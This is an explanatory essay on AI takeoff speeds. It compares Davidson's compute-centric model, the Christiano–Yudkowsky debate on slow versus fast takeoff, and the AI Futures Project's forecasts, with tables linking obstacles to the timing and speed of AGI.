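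In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains why some tasks may be much harder for AI than others. AI does well when training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check, and mistakes do little harm. It also never gets bored or needs sleep. A task that benefits from none of these advantages could take much longer to automate. He estimates that people have already automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people farmed, but the methods they used don't come close to automating the rest.

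An obstacle to AGI wouldn't stop AI from spreading, because existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed job at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly less than $1,000 in ten.

Widespread use could still lag behind ability. Davidson thinks AI will probably take about three years to go from being *able* to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. If developers can make AI do what people intend, he expects it to take about ten years to go from *actually* doing 20% of the work to doing more than 95%. Employers have to reorganise, workers may resist, and people will be cautious about letting AI make important decisions.

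### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what comes before AGI

Christiano expects AI to transform the world before AGI arrives, because a crude version of a technology is usually easier to build than the finished product, and he thinks a crude AGI would be almost as important as a complete one. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

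Davidson uses an economic model to estimate how large the earlier effects could be. If AI did half of all economic tasks, people could spend twice as much time on the other half, which would double output. AI could also do far more of its own tasks than people did, so output might rise as much as eightfold, but the tasks that only people could do would still limit it.

Christiano describes a slow takeoff as AI having a bigger effect *sooner*, which Yudkowsky objected to in a 2021 discussion with him. The description is true if both sides agree on when superintelligence will arrive, but they don't. Suppose one person expects superintelligence to arrive without warning in 2030, and another expects a slow takeoff in which AI starts to transform the economy in 2035 and becomes superintelligent in 2045. The second person expects the first big effects ten years before superintelligence, but five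 years later than the first person does.

Yudkowsky is right about this, and it matters for anyone who expects obstacles. A world without dramatic economic change might just be heading for a late takeoff, but someone who hears that a slow takeoff means early effects could conclude that it must be heading for a sudden one.

He also denies that an almost complete technology has almost the full effect. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as people, but they have developed nothing close to human technology such as spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage.

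So far, events support Christiano on this point. By late 2026, AI that fell short of AGI was speeding up AI research, and Nvidia's revenue had passed $115 billion a quarter. But world output was growing far more slowly than the roughly 19% a year needed to double in four years. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay close to its usual path until AI suddenly ends it, and the evidence can't rule that out.

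### How Davidson connects the date with the speed

Davidson's model starts with a median estimate of about 10³⁶ operations for the effective compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. He then guesses that AGI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of cognitive work, though this gap could be anywhere from tenfold to 100-million-fold. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Comparisons between brain size and IQ suggest a gap of only about 100-fold.

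The duration of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by how fast companies cross it. In the simplest version of the model, they gain a factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. Spending, chips and algorithms together contribute a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the remaining factor of 1,000 takes about eight years.

Davidson then adds details to the simple version, such as bottlenecks in research and production, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years. Takeoff shortens to five years when AI also helps with research and makes the economy grow faster. Open Philanthropy, which published the report, gives a median of just under three years across 10,000 simulations with different inputs.

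If AGI is easier to train, it arrives sooner, and takeoff is usually faster for two reasons. First, the gap can't be larger than the distance between existing AI and AGI, which is shorter when AGI is easier to train. Second, companies would reach the gap while their largest training runs still used only a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it quickly by using a larger share, without waiting for new factories.

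Davidson compared two sets of assumptions about how hard AGI is to train. The last three rows give his own probabilities, which differ from the simulation results because he adjusted for things the model leaves out.

| | Median requirement of 10³⁶ operations | Median requirement of 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for AI that can do all cognitive work | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
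| Middle 80% of takeoffs | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| Davidson's chance of takeoff in under a year | 25% | 40% |
| In under three years | 50% | 70% |
| In under ten years | 80% | 90% |

Raising the requirement 100,000-fold therefore delays AGI by about ten years but lengthens the median takeoff by little more than one year. Davidson finds it hard to get a takeoff of over ten years unless AGI needs at least 10³⁸ operations. AI that could do 20% of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, so investors would spend heavily on it and AI would speed up its own development. AGI would have to be extremely hard to build for researchers to need decades more after reaching that point.

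If instead the requirement for AGI stays the same and only the gap widens, AI can do 20% of cognitive work earlier and has longer to help with the rest. Takeoff is then slower, but AGI comes *sooner*, much as in the example of the 30-year research project.

These simulations also used the low growth rates that made the model's AGI dates too late. At 3.6-fold growth a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 7.2 years. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold, it takes 3.9 years, even without further acceleration. Better data therefore suggest a faster takeoff as well as an earlier AGI.

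Davidson's results are close to Christiano's dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. In the median figures, world output is doubling every 8.4 years when AI is five years from being able to do all cognitive work, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Interpolating between those figures gives growth of a little over 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, just short of the doubling that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. The real economy would probably respond more slowly, because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use.

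### Why a late AGI may not be a slow one

Davidson associates a late AGI with a slower takeoff, whereas Sandberg and Shulman associate it with a faster one, because they imagine different reasons for the delay. If AGI is late because it needs a vast amount of effective compute, companies have to scale up in steps, and each step produces something useful. If it is late because nobody has had the right idea, hardware accumulates in the meantime and is already available when someone has it.

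Davidson's model treats every improvement in algorithms as a way to get more out of the same chips, so it can't represent a missing idea that AGI depends on. He gives about a 6% chance to a large jump around human-level ability, meaning more than ten years of ordinary progress at once. Anyone who expects AGI to require a new kind of AI should put that chance much higher. Genewein and colleagues think a shift to a new kind of AI is nearly impossible to predict, but is most likely when researchers can no longer get much further by improving existing methods.

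### Hidden steps in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project also changed its takeoff forecasts to allow for obstacles. It measures takeoff as the time from the Automated Coder to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Until mid-2026, companies in its model benefited from a better algorithm straight away. Real companies have to train a new AI model first, and including this step made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

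The forecasters acknowledged that they might have missed similar steps. Brendan Halstead was especially worried about serial bottlenecks, stages of research that have to happen one after another however many AI workers a company has. He therefore gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff of six months. If the chance of a shorter takeoff had originally been 40%, this change would lower it to 30%.

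He shortened the longest takeoffs too, because the model doesn't account for AI helping to design and make chips. He capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, so a 12-year takeoff would stay that long only a quarter of the time. Eli Lifland also made his takeoff forecast faster than the model's, for similar reasons.

Halstead allows only months for unknown obstacles during takeoff, though he allows for much longer delays before it. But the people with long timelines whom Tadepalli describes expect the serious obstacles to come during takeoff, so they would add years to it.

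### What an observer would see beforehand

| Obstacle | Effect on the date of AGI | Effect on takeoff | What an observer would see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate problems | Later, unless AI can solve many of them at once | Gradual, but possibly quick near the end | Small improvements in many areas, with no single ability holding AI back |
| One missing idea | Later by an unpredictable amount | Sudden, and more so if chips have piled up for longer | Some ability that hardly improves with more computing power, and perhaps an obscure method that few people use |
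| A very high requirement for effective compute | Later | Slower | Progress that depends closely on spending and the supply of chips |
| A few stubborn tasks at the end | AGI comes later, but large effects come well before it | Gradual for most work; the last step could be sudden | Widespread use and high revenue, while people still do the same few kinds of work |

The record up to December 2026 best fits the pattern in which the last tasks are hard to automate. AI was solving famous problems in mathematics and speeding up AI research, but it still fell short of a good employee in judgement, consistency and learning on the job.

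New models often improved at several very different things at once. In 2026, for example, Claude models got much better at both controlling robots and learning unfamiliar games. That would be surprising if a separate obstacle held back each ability.

More than the "last tasks" remained. AI fell short of the professional on about five out of six projects in the Remote Labor Index. Its success rate of about one in six is below the 20% at which Davidson starts measuring takeoff, though the two figures measure different things, and nobody has a good estimate of the share of all cognitive work that AI can do.

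Some of the stubborn tasks could also require an idea that nobody has had yet. Genewein and colleagues say there is fairly broad agreement that existing methods need additions such as continual learning before they can reach AGI. If continual learning needs a new idea, AI could spread gradually for years and then improve suddenly when someone finds that idea, because the chips and customers would already be there. Until the breakthrough, this would look much like an ordinary engineering problem to outsiders.
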